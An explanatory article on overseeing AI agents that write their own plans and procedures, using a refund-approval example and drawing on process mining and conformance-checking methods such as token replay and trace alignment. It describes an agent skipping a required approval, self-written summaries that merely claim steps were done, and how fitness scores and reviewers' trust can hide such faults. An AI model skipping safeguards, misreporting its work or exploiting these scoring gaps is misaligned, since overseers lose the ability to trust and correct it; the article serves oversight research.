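# Overseeing AI systems that write the task specifications they then execute

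## What does it mean for an AI system to write its own task specification?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a database query or a payment service and responding to the results. A task specification is any written statement of what to do, how to do it, or what counts as done. People used to write nearly all task specifications, but agents now write many of them too. Before starting work, an agent may draft a plan, a list of requirements, a set of tests, or a page of instructions for other agents, and that text then directs the agent's own work.

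When an AI system writes its own task specification, people have much less to write, but checking is harder. Someone who writes a procedure knows what they meant by it, but someone who receives it along with the finished work has to check both whether the procedure matches the request and whether the work matches the procedure.

### The refund case

A shop manager gives an agent this instruction: refund customers whose goods arrived damaged; any refund above €500 needs a manager's approval. The agent turns it into a procedure:

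- C: check the order
- E: examine the evidence of damage
- A: obtain a manager's approval, if the amount is above €500
- P: pay the refund
- N: notify the customer

It then works through the day's claims. A refund of €80 produces the sequence C, E, P, N, and a refund of €620 produces C, E, A, P, N. Each sequence is a trace, an ordered record of the steps taken in one run or one case (here, one claim).

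A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open an order or pay anyone. The harness, the software around the model, carries out these actions. It gives the model tools, runs its tool calls and records them.

The manager never mentioned C, E or N, so the agent made the decision to include them. These count as decisions even though no shop could sensibly pay refunds without looking at the order and the evidence, and few managers would object to a message to the customer. The agent also had to settle matters that the instruction leaves open, such as whether a photograph is enough evidence or whether a dented box counts as damaged goods.

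### Two gaps, and an unreliable record

Suppose a customer reports two broken lamps at €300 each and receives a single €600 refund without the approval that the manager's rule requires. This can happen in two different ways.

The agent may have written the wrong rule, for instance "obtain approval if the price of the item is above €500". Neither lamp costs that much, so the agent follows its procedure exactly and the trace reads C, E, P, N. This fault belongs to the intent gap, the difference between what a person wants and what the specification requires. Alternatively, the agent may have written the right rule and skipped the approval anyway, which produces the same trace. This fault belongs to the execution gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what the agent does.

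A reviewer therefore can't tell from the trace alone which fault occurred. Comparing the trace with the written procedure exposes the skipped approval but not the wrong rule, because in that case the run matches the procedure. To catch the wrong rule, someone has to compare the procedure with the manager's request. The two faults can also cancel out. An agent that writes the per-item rule, ignores it and asks for approval of the €600 has done what the manager wanted, but its procedure will fail as soon as an agent follows it.

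Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses "intent gap" more broadly, for the whole distance between what a user means and what a program does. The narrower sense covers only the part between what the user means and the written specification. His example is a simple request for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both are fair readings of the request. The software architect Markus Eisele, in an article for O'Reilly, points out that executing a specification faithfully makes errors in it harder to diagnose, because the result looks coherent and may pass every check the user supplied.

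A reviewer also seldom watches the work itself and relies instead on a record, which may be wrong. If the harness adds an entry each time the agent calls the approval tool, that entry is decent evidence that a request went out, though not that the manager read it. If the agent writes its own summary at the end of the day, "approval obtained" is only the agent's claim.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis of this problem by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. A coding agent submits its work with an explanation of what it did and why. Reviewers tend to accept the stated intent, which makes their review less independent. The researchers worked from public descriptions of how AI companies operate, so they identified a weakness in the review process but did not measure how often it misleads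 reviewers.

### The forms these specifications take

If the agent writes the refund procedure for today's claims only, the procedure is a plan, meaning a specification that sets out the steps for one task. Plans are now an ordinary product feature. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent inspects the code and drafts a plan file, which the developer can read, edit or approve before the agent changes anything. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for moving a project's automated tests from one service to another, which listed the affected files and required proof that the new service worked before anyone retired the old one. GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026) announced that companies can track how much their staff use the equivalent feature in its coding assistant.

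An agent may also write specifications for other agents. Prithvi Rajasekaran of the AI company Anthropic described such a system in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator agent builds the product, and an evaluator agent tests it. The agents communicate by writing and reading files. Given one sentence asking for a tool to make retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor, character behaviours and a test mode, the planner produced a specification of 16 features. These included music, an AI-assisted level designer and export with shareable links, none of which were in the request. The planner was following Rajasekaran's instruction to be ambitious, but the request determined only a small part of what the system built.

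Acceptance tests define what counts as done. For the refund agent, one test might require that a €600 refund without approval be refused. In Anthropic's harness, the generator and the evaluator, both language models, negotiated a "sprint contract" before each stage of the build. The generator proposed what it would make and how to verify success, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. One contract, for the level editor, contained 27 criteria. A later version of the harness, with a stronger model, dropped the stages but kept the planner, because the generator built a less complete product without the planner.

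Teams that program with AI increasingly write down the requirements, design and acceptance criteria before the code, a practice called specification-driven, or spec-driven, development. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, compared three spec-driven tools, Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl, and found the term's definition still in flux. Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, has four phases: specification, plan, tasks and implementation. Each phase produces a text file that feeds the next. Spec Kit's "constitution", which Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026) describes as a foundational rulebook, governs all four phases.

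The home page of spec-first, a smaller tool, gives an example of a machine-written specification. The user asks for a small to-do app for adding items, ticking them off and filtering them. The agent asks whether the items should survive a reload, then writes a specification with three steps and three criteria for "done". A second agent, which has not seen the conversation, reviews the draft critically. It cuts a step for reordering items by dragging because nobody asked for it, and adds a criterion that the app must reject an empty title. The added criterion is sensible, but the user didn't ask for it either, so it is another machine guess about what the user wants.

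Practitioners disagree about how much specification writing is worthwhile. Orint and Hirning (2026), in *Engineering the Frontier Firm*, report that Microsoft's internal IT organisation now treats the specification as the primary product of development, ahead of the code. Eisele, in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, prefers to write a short brief for each change and delete most of it once the change ships, because long documents go out of date and agents stop attending to them. Lahiri objects that even thorough documents in ordinary language contain nothing a computer can check mechanically.

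Formal specifications address that complaint. Lahiri ranks the checkable forms by how much they cover. A test fixes the answer for one input. An assertion inside the program checks every execution as it happens. A verifier can prove that a logical contract holds for all possible inputs. As a logical contract, the refund rule would be: for every payment *p*, if amount(*p*) > 500, then an approval of *p* comes before *p*. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a compiler can generate the program from them. The 3DGen system, which Lahiri describes, uses several agents to translate the prose of internet standards into one of these languages. A compiler then produces code for reading network data, with a proof that the code matches the specification. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. The execution gap nearly vanishes because the specification is effectively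 the program, so almost all the remaining risk is in the translation from prose. A verifier could still prove that a program satisfies a formal contract that says "item" where the manager meant "refund".

The last form is the skill, a stored procedure that an agent loads for a whole class of tasks. It is usually a text file with optional scripts. The planner in Anthropic's harness read a stored skill for visual design and used it to write the design part of its specification. If the refund agent saves its five steps for next month's claims, they become a skill, and any wrong rule in them will be repeated on every claim it applies to. Agents keep such files for a practical reason, which Osmani explains in *Long-running Agents*: the agent remembers nothing from one session to the next, so the plan, working notes and standing rules have to be stored on disk. How well agents write reusable procedures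 from their own past runs is a separate question.

### From author to reviewer

A weak specification does limited damage when an agent stops every few minutes for a person to check the result, but agents now run for much longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can complete. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that, according to METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, the strongest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

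The measure needs care here because it is based on tasks that somebody had already specified. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks in the suite in use earlier in 2026 are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Faisal reports that the same models still do worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement, and deciding what a loose instruction ought to mean looks more like that kind of work.

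The person's job has also changed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator does the long-term planning, a collaborator or consultant revises a plan the agent drafted, and an approver or observer is less involved still. Lahiri describes the same shift in programming, from author to supervisor, and sometimes to a consumer who never reads the code. Reviewing a specification also takes work. According to Eisele, one popular workflow left teams with plans of up to 1,000 lines. Engineers reviewed those plans but gave the code little scrutiny, even though it could still drift from the plan they had approved.

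### How common the practice is

In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. These figures don't show who writes the agents' task specifications.

The best evidence suggests that people still do most of the specifying when they are present. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent, so the resulting percentages are approximate. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what counts as done, and the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions. The agent's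 share of planning varied widely across sessions, and it worked longest between check-ins where it had done most of the specifying. In sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, each user message set off about 16 actions, compared with about eight where the user kept control of execution. The study excludes automated runs, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and in which no person is available to settle unclear points.

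Many public code repositories include a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found such files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. A third of these instruction sets either contained text from a generator, a tool or another project, or first appeared in a change signed by a coding agent. Agents had also signed 24.5% of all changes to the files. These figures give only a rough idea of how much of the text machines wrote, because many tools leave no signature and text copied from another project may well be a person's work.

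Less popular projects have adopted the practice more slowly. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) sampled 10,008 repositories across all levels of popularity and found agent configuration files in 8.45% of them.

Coding agents' plans rarely appear in public. In May 2026, Abubakar and colleagues searched 36,710 software projects, looking in the folders where coding tools keep their plans, and found 85 plan files in ten projects, with 66 of the files in a single project. Since many coding tools offer planning, the low count probably reflects how seldom anyone keeps plans more than how seldom agents write them. The search will also have missed some plans stored in other folders. A reviewer who arrives a month later will often find the code but not the plan that the agent was supposed to follow.

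## What has process mining learned about models that differ from practice?

Companies had procedures on paper that didn't match the real work long before AI agents started writing procedures. Process mining studies how work actually runs, using the event data that business software stores. Research began in the late 1990s, and more than 40 commercial tools were available by 2022, according to van der Aalst and Carmona's *Process Mining Handbook* (2022). Researchers have developed measures of how well a model matches recorded work. They have also found many ways that a model can score well and still misrepresent the work, which matters to anyone who has to judge a procedure that an agent wrote.

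### From an event log to a model

An event log is a collection of traces in which each event has at least a case, an activity and a time or position. In the refund example, each case is a claim, and an entry might show that activity P, paying the refund, took place on claim 117 at 14:05. Business software usually records these entries automatically, as a harness does, and they can reveal changes that don't show on a finished form. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi give the example of a signed invoice for $120 with a posting date of 10 February. The log shows that Mike entered the invoice on 12 February for $100, and that John raised it to $120 a minute before he signed. The log can't be relied on to reveal such changes if the person under audit can edit it, a possibility the paper sets aside.

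Process discovery uses an algorithm to build a process model from an event log. Suppose the shop's log contains 20 claims. C, E, A, P and N again stand for check, evidence, approval, payment and notification.

- 12 claims: C, E, P, N
- 5 claims: C, E, A, P, N
- 3 claims: C, E, N, P

The simplest method is to count how often one activity directly follows another within the same case. Van der Aalst's *Foundations of Process Discovery* starts with this method.

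| Activity | What came directly next |
|---|---|
| start of the case | C (20) |
| C | E (20) |
| E | P (12), A (5), N (3) |
| A | P (5) |
| P | N (17), end of the case (3) |
| N | end of the case (17), P (3) |

A directly-follows graph has a node for each activity and an arrow for each counted pair, labelled with its count. The graph allows any path along the arrows from start to end. Arrows run from P to N and from N to P, so it allows C, E, P, N, P, in which the shop pays the customer twice. It also allows C, E, N, in which the shop notifies the customer but never pays. Neither sequence occurs in the log. In the graph, only the latest activity determines what may come next, so an earlier payment doesn't rule out a second one.

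The inductive miner, a discovery algorithm that appears in several process mining tools, starts from the same graph but looks for a way to divide the activities into groups. It tries four kinds of division in this order:

- exclusive choice: no arrows run between the groups, so each case passes through only one of them
- sequence: paths lead from earlier groups to later ones and never back
- parallel: every activity in one group has arrows to and from every activity in the others, and a case can start or end in any group
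- loop: one group contains all the starting and finishing activities, and the others only lead from its end back to its start

When a division works, the algorithm splits the log the same way and repeats the process on each part until every part contains a single activity.

All the activities in the refund log are linked, so an exclusive choice is impossible. A sequence works, with C first, then E, then A, then P and N grouped together because the arrows between them run both ways. C and E occur once in every claim, but A occurs in only five of the 20, so the algorithm makes it optional. P comes before N in 17 claims and after it in three, so only the parallel division works for that pair. The finished model is C, then E, then optionally A, then P and N in either order.

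This model no longer allows a second payment. It allows four routes, three of which appear in the log. The fourth is C, E, A, N, P, in which the shop obtains approval and notifies the customer before paying. P and N occurred in either order in other claims, so it is reasonable to guess that they could after an approval too.

### Four measures of quality

Researchers use four measures to judge a model against a log. Fitness is how much of the recorded behaviour the model allows. Precision is how little other behaviour it allows. Generalization is how likely the model is to allow new cases from the same process. Simplicity is how easy the model is to understand, which researchers often estimate by counting nodes and branches.

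Two extreme models show why one measure isn't enough. One is the "flower model", which allows its activities in any order (Tax, 2019, *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data*). For the refund process, it would allow all the recorded claims, and also N, P, P, C. It is very simple, its fitness is perfect, and it will allow any future claim that uses the same five activities. But its precision is close to zero, because the recorded traces are a tiny part of what it allows. An agent could follow it and still pay a claim before looking at the order.

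A model at the other extreme just lists the three recorded traces as alternatives. It has perfect fitness and precision but no generalization, because a new claim that went C, E, A, N, P would not fit it. Such a list is also unreadable for most real processes. One hospital log that researchers use for testing contains 1,050 cases, and about four in five of its traces are distinct, so the list would have more than 800 entries.

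The inductive miner's refund model lies between the two. It allows every recorded trace, and three of its four routes occur in the log, so its precision is 0.75 by the crudest count. The measures used in practice are finer. One common fitness measure, for instance, gives partial credit to a trace that almost fits. It uses trace alignment, which finds the closest step-by-step match between the trace and a path through the model.

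The measures conflict because a log contains only what happened. A missing route may be forbidden or just rare, and there is no way to tell which from the log. Allowing it may improve generalization but lowers precision. Van der Aalst compares a log with ten throws of a die: 4, 5, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4, 1, 2, 3. In this sample an odd number follows every even one, and a model fitted closely enough to the sample would include that pattern as a rule. More data helps only to a limited extent, because ten activities that can occur in any order have 3,628,800 possible sequences. Describing every rare exception exactly also makes the model less simple, because it takes more and more branches.

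Generalization is the hardest of the four to measure. Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and La Rosa (2022), in *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery*, describe three overlapping sets: the behaviour in the log, the behaviour the model allows, and everything the true process could produce. Nobody knows the full contents of the last set, so any measure has to assume something about cases that haven't happened yet. Their measure assumes that a repeated sequence in the log should be modelled as a loop, and that activities seen in both orders should be modelled as parallel. A simpler method is to hide part of the log, discover a model from the rest and measure its fitness on the hidden part. A flower model would normally get a perfect score on that test too, so a good result means little unless precision is also high.

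### How well the algorithms do

The most thorough comparison in this literature is now nine years old. Augusto, Conforti and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs*, screened 2,820 studies and identified 35 discovery methods. They ran seven of these on 24 real logs, half public and half from companies, ranging from 225 to 787,657 cases. Besides the four measures above, they reported the F-score, the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, 2fp/(f + p), which is high only when both are high.

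No method was best at everything. The Inductive Miner did best on fitness, reaching 0.90 or more on 20 of the 24 logs. The Evolutionary Tree Miner, a genetic algorithm, did best on precision, but it hit the four-hour time limit on 22 logs. Split Miner, which also starts from a directly-follows graph, had the best F-scores and usually finished in under a second. When the researchers tuned four of the methods for F-score, Split Miner came top on 20 logs. The hospital log with 1,050 cases, which covers patients with sepsis, shows the differences clearly at the default settings:

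| Method | Fitness | Precision | F-score | Nodes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Miner | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 50 |
| Evolutionary Tree Miner | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 108 |
| Split Miner | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 31 |

The Inductive Miner's results are roughly what its design suggests. When it can't divide the log cleanly, it can allow the remaining activities in any order, which preserves fitness but lowers precision. Split Miner has the highest F-score here, but its model leaves out a fair amount of what happened to the patients. Someone who wants a readable overview might accept that, but an auditor looking for unusual treatment probably wouldn't.

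Augusto and colleagues also cite two recurrent faults of discovery methods from an earlier review by De Weerdt and colleagues. The models are often large and tangled ("spaghetti-like"), and they either fit the log badly or allow too much behaviour. In an extreme example from their own results, one method produced a model with 4,370 nodes from a company log with only 20 different activities, while the Inductive Miner's model had 32. On a log with 310 activities, only one of the seven methods, the Evolutionary Tree Miner, produced a model whose accuracy the researchers could measure. That model scored 1.00 for precision and 0.10 for fitness, which means that the little behaviour it allowed did appear in the log, but it missed nearly everything else there.

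Some of the better scores also depend on filtering the logs first. On three of the public data sets, every method scored close to zero or produced nothing measurable until the researchers removed infrequent behaviour. Newer algorithms may well do better than these seven, but they can't remove the underlying conflict, which arises because the log is incomplete.

### Why a good score can mislead

The refund model would score highly on all four measures, but it omits the €500 limit. The algorithm used only the order of activities, and only some claims included approval, so approval is optional in the model. The €600 refund for two broken lamps, paid without approval, has the trace C, E, P, N and fits perfectly, because fitness measures how well a model covers recorded practice, including violations.

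Some steps leave no record. In *Case Study* (2023), published by Fluxicon, a maker of process mining software, auditors from the City of Vienna describe their analysis of the city's purchasing. Two people had to release any order above €20,000, and this rule was followed in all but one case, where one of the two had no authority to release an order of that size. The guidelines also required a check of every invoice before payment, but the log recorded only some of these checks. The auditors could not tell whether staff had skipped the others or had done them without recording them. In either case, an algorithm that builds a model from the log would make the check optional, and the model would fit the log perfectly. Similarly, the shop's log would not show a refund approval that the manager gives over the phone.

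The choice of case can hide a violation. The lamp refund needed approval as a single €600 payment, but if the shop treats each item, rather than each claim, as a case, the log contains two €300 refunds that needed no approval. Auditors face the same choice with purchase orders. Jans and colleagues treated each order line as a case because payments referred to lines, although staff signed and released whole orders. One signature on a five-line order then belongs to five cases, and anyone counting signatures has to allow for that.

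Activity names also matter. Tax worked with data from sensors in people's homes, and one of his techniques uses the time of day to split "eating" into breakfast, lunch and dinner, because a model that treats them as one activity loses the structure of the day. The same could happen with an agent whose harness records every lookup as "query database". Checking the order and examining the evidence would become one activity, and a run that did only one of them could look complete. Tax also studied what he calls chaotic activities, which cause discovery methods to produce models that allow too much behavior. A customer's phone call, which can come at any point in a claim, is probably a good example.

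Discovery depends on the order of events, so bad timestamps can badly distort the model. Van der Aalst mentions records that give only the date, and dates with the day and month swapped. The parallel part of the model from the refund log depends entirely on three claims in which N came before P. If the payment system records only dates, that order might just reflect how the log was sorted.

Work also changes during the period a log covers. Suppose the shop raises its approval limit from €300 to €500 in June. The log for the year will contain €400 refunds with approval and €400 refunds without it. The staff may have followed the current rule every time, but the log makes their practice look careless. A discovered model of the whole year would combine two procedures that never applied to the same claim.

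Most tools have sliders that hide infrequent activities or paths, which quickly makes the model look simpler. In a hospital example that van der Aalst uses, 3% of the distinct traces account for 57% of the patients, so a model built only from those traces is clean but leaves out 43% of the patients. Van der Aalst (2019), in *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, adds that the rare cases are likely to cause most of the compliance problems. In the refund log, hiding every activity with fewer than ten occurrences removes the manager's approval, the one step the manager asked for.

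The numbers that remain may also be wrong. A tool can delete A from the traces and count again, which raises the number of times P directly follows E from 12 to 17. Or it can erase A from the finished graph, which is faster but leaves the count at 12, so five claims seem to disappear after the evidence check. Van der Aalst found that most commercial tools used the faster method. His example has 1,000 invented cases. Half go from *a* to *b* to *c*, taking a day for each step, and half go straight from *a* to *c* in ten days. With *b* hidden, a correct graph shows 1,000 cases and an average of six days between *a* and *c*. The faster method produces a graph that shows 500 cases and an average of ten days.

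His main complaint is that directly-follows graphs can mislead even when they are correct. He simulated 10,000 cases of a simple process that began with a request and ended with archiving. In between, a payment, a confirmation and an exchange of information ran independently of one another. Disco and Celonis, two leading tools, both drew arrows between almost all the activities, including loops between payment and confirmation, although each happened at most once per case. When he removed as many arrows as the software allowed, the two tools produced different graphs from the same log. In the Celonis graph, payment seemed to require a confirmation first, which was false. Both tools also reported an average of 1.5 days from request to confirmation. The true average was 3.5 days, but the tools counted only the 2,530 cases in which the confirmation came directly after the request.

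Three discovery algorithms in the open-source tool ProM recovered the correct behaviour from the same data. The test was easy, since the simulated process was orderly and its log had no errors, but it shows that the false loops came from the graph, not the data. According to van der Aalst and Carmona, commercial tools still typically used such graphs in 2022.

### Work as imagined and work as done

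A model can describe how work should go or how it does go, and the same diagram can serve for either. A claim that breaks the manager's refund rule was handled wrongly, because the rule describes how work should go, whereas a claim that doesn't fit a discovered model may only show that the model is incomplete. Confusing the two can turn a bad habit into an instruction. For example, giving an agent the discovered refund model as its procedure makes approval officially optional.

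Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel draw a related distinction between work as imagined and work as done. The first is what managers, designers and procedure writers suppose happens, and the second is what people do under the conditions they meet, which the writers could not fully foresee. In their view, a departure from the procedure isn't automatically a fault and may be what keeps the work going. For example, a clerk who skips the photographs because the courier has already reported a crashed van is breaking the refund procedure sensibly. An event log gives evidence only about the part of work as done that leaves a record. An agent that writes a procedure before handling any claims is describing work as imagined.

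Jans and colleagues compared the designed purchasing process with actual practice at a European financial services firm, using a log of 10,000 purchase-order lines. The activities were creating an order, possibly changing a line, signing, releasing, recording the receipt of the goods, recording the invoice and paying. Eight patterns covered 91% of the lines, so most purchasing followed the firm's design. In one pattern, 3,066 lines went from release to invoice and payment with no receipt of goods. The system allowed this whenever an employee had switched off the receipt requirement for the line, which is reasonable for something like a consultant's fee, even though it looks like a missing safeguard. Another pattern had no signature. The firm permitted this under certain conditions, so the researchers treated it as something to test before calling it a violation.

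Jans and colleagues then checked specific rules line by line. Every payment followed an invoice with the same reference number, and nobody had both signed and released the same order. In 21 cases, however, the person who released the order also recorded the receipt of the goods. Firms separate these two tasks because someone who does both can approve a purchase and then confirm a delivery that never came. This happened because the firm had not configured its system to enforce the separation. They do not say that anyone used this gap for fraud.

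A discovered model of the activities would not have exposed these 21 cases, however good its scores. The problem was who carried out the steps, which could still have been complete and in the right order. The researchers found the cases by testing an explicit rule against the log, which included people's names.

A later study by the same team suggests that conventional audits miss such things. In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) analysed purchasing data from a large global bank and found payments without approval and breaches of the separation of duties. The bank's internal auditors had examined the same data by conventional methods and found none of these.

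In a question session on the BPM Conference website, Jans said that checking a log against a model turns up more deviations than auditors can inspect by hand. They can inspect a sample instead, or use software to help sort the deviations into exceptions and anomalies, with an auditor involved in the sorting. At the European firm, sorting them meant knowing that a missing goods receipt could be legitimate but a receipt from the wrong person was not.

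## How is a run compared with a written procedure?

Finding where a run deviates from the written procedure is mostly mechanical, but judging whether the deviation matters takes knowledge of the work. Suppose an agent handles a refund of €620, and the procedure for refunds above €500 is to check the order, examine the evidence, obtain approval, pay, and notify. The harness records all of these steps in order except the approval, so the agent skipped it.

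The outcome does not reveal this, because the customer has the money and the message, just as after a correct run. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests for agents, finds the same limitation in benchmarks that inspect only the final state. Checking whether the agent followed the procedure requires a trace of the run. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service agents in regulated businesses, the software keeps a numbered record of every message and tool call, and a program uses the numbers to check the order of the steps. The record also shows whether the customer, the agent or the surrounding software took each action. In the refund case, that would prevent an agent's message about the manager's consent from counting as the consent itself.

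In process mining, comparing a run with a written procedure is called conformance checking. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) names three main techniques: token replay, trace alignment and checking against rules. It adds that companies still make little use of them, partly because of the computing effort and partly because many have no process model to compare runs with. The lack of a model is less of a problem for an agent that wrote out its procedure before it started.

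### Token replay

Token replay represents the procedure as a Petri net, a diagram of steps with a place before and after each one. A token marks how far the run has got. A step can happen only when the place before it holds a token. The step consumes that token and produces a new one in the place after it. Parallel steps need several tokens at once.

The replay goes through the trace event by event and keeps four counts, which Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, define as follows:

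- *p*: tokens produced
- *c*: tokens consumed
- *m*: missing tokens, which the replay had to add because a recorded step had none to consume
- *r*: remaining tokens, left over at the end

The first token counts as produced and the last one as consumed. For the refund without approval, the counts develop like this:

| Event | What the replay does | *p* | *c* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | puts a token before C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
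| C | moves the token on, to the place before E | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E | moves the token on, to the place before A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| P | finds no token before P, adds one and moves it on | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| N | moves that token on, to the final place | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| end | removes the token from the final place | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The token before A never moved, so *r* = 1. At the end *p* + *m* should equal *c* + *r*, and here both are 6. The fitness of the trace is:

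fitness = ½(1 − *m*/*c*) + ½(1 − *r*/*p*) = ½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 1/5) = 0.8

The first half of the formula penalises steps that happened too soon, and the second half penalises work left unfinished. The positions of the tokens also show where the fault is. One was missing before P and one was stuck before A, so the run skipped the approval.

The method's weakness is that it continues past deviations by adding tokens that no step produced. Suppose the agent pays first and asks for approval afterwards, so the run is C, E, P, A, N. The token left before A now allows the late approval to be replayed as a normal step. The counts become *p* = 6, *c* = 6, *m* = 1 and *r* = 1, and fitness rises to 0.83. In a run with many deviations, the added tokens can accumulate until almost any step looks possible, making the score too high. This problem is known as token flooding, and Berti and van der Aalst's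 version of the method tries to identify the superfluous tokens.

The score also depends on how the procedure was drawn. Many Petri nets contain silent steps, which move tokens but leave no event in the log, for example to bypass an optional activity. Adding one silent step before C raises both *p* and *c* to 6, and the run without approval then scores 0.83 instead of 0.80, although the agent did the same thing. *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) still reports replay scores next to trace alignment scores, but because of this effect it doesn't pool the replay scores across models simplified to different degrees.

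### Trace alignment

Trace alignment writes the recorded run beside the closest complete run of the procedure and leaves a gap wherever one has a step that the other lacks:

| Recorded run | C | E | (gap) | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | C | E | A | P | N |

A matched pair adds no penalty. An unmatched step normally adds a penalty of 1, whether the run left it out or added it. The total penalty in this example is 1. To calculate a fitness score, *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, divides the total penalty by the worst case, in which nothing matches. Here, the worst case is a penalty of 9, from four unmatched recorded events and five unmatched steps of the procedure.

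fitness = 1 − 1/(4 + 5) ≈ 0.89

Replay repairs each problem as it occurs, without looking ahead, so it can end up in a state that the procedure could never reach. Trace alignment compares the run with the closest complete run that the procedure permits and counts the differences. In the run with the late approval, it finds one approval missing before the payment and one too many after it. That makes 2 differences out of a possible 10, for a fitness of 0.80. Trace alignment therefore scores the late approval lower than no approval, whereas replay scores it higher.

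A run may also have more than one closest match. The run C, E, P, A, N can equally be read as having the approval on time, a stray payment before it and the proper payment missing, which is also two deviations. A tool usually reports only one of these matches, and a reviewer who reads "payment missing" may look for the wrong fault.

Finding the closest match is a shortest-path problem. Each point on the path combines a position in the trace with a state of the procedure. The refund example has five positions in the trace and six states in the procedure, so there are only 30 combinations. Parallel work makes the problem hard. Twenty activities that can happen in any order give the procedure more than a million possible states, one for each combination of finished and unfinished activities.

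*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) proves that this difficulty is unavoidable for some models. For safe and sound workflow nets, a standard type of model in process mining, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for problems this hard. It becomes tractable when the number of tokens stays below a fixed limit, or when the procedure consists of nested blocks in which each activity appears only once. These are worst-case results, and many real cases are much easier. One agent's refund procedure is trivial to check, but a plan that runs many agents in parallel, with the same activities in several branches, may not be. Replay is faster, which is Berti and van der Aalst's main reason for reviving it.

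### A good score for a bad run

The agent received fairly high scores of 0.80 and 0.89 even though it left out the only safeguard the manager had asked for. It would have received the same scores if it had obtained approval but forgotten to notify the customer.

A skipped step lowers the score less in a longer procedure. If a procedure has *n* steps in a fixed order and the agent skips one, replay gives a score of 1 − 1/*n* and trace alignment gives 1 − 1/(2*n* − 1). For 50 steps, the scores are 0.98 and 0.99. Scoring several runs together can also hide faults. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* (2019) gives an example in which a log with one faulty run has a replay fitness of 0.833, and adding a second, longer faulty run raises it to 0.846.

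Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen compare an example log of 1,391 compensation claims with a model that allows only one path, ending in rejection. Only 455 claims followed that path, and 461 customers received a payment, which the model does not allow. The model's fitness is still high, at 0.8, because most claims share several steps with it.

An obvious remedy is to charge more for the steps that matter. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest that skipping a payment might cost far more than skipping a minor check, and some cost functions designate certain steps as milestones, with a very large penalty for leaving them out. Suppose that skipping the approval costs 10 and everything else still costs 1:

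| Run | Token replay | Trace alignment, equal costs | Trace alignment, skipped approval costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, E, A, P, N (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, E, P, N (no approval) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| C, E, A, P (no notification) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| C, E, P, A, N (approval after payment) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The weights now separate the missing approval from the missing notification, but they make the late approval look better than before. A skipped approval now carries such a high penalty that the algorithm returns the other explanation, in which the approval was fine and the payment was in the wrong place. Raising the penalty for a misplaced payment would fix this, but the analyst has to think of doing so.

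*History-based construction of log-process alignments for conformance checking* describes hand-set penalties for deviations as error-prone and derives them from past runs instead, to find the most probable explanation of a deviation. This is useful for diagnosis but riskier as a measure of severity, because a violation could receive a low penalty simply because agents commit it often.

The penalty for a violation can also depend on its size. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) replaces the all-or-nothing penalty with one that grows with the violation. In its example, a value of 35, halfway between a limit of 30 and an upper bound of 40, gets a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1. This makes sense for something like a late delivery, but it suits an approval limit less well. An unapproved refund of €510 would get almost no penalty, and the manager presumably set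 the limit at €500 to avoid arguments about small excesses.

All these calculations also assume that somebody has selected the procedure for refunds above €500 as the one to compare the run against. The run without approval would score 1.00 against the model discovered from the shop's log, because approval is optional in that model.

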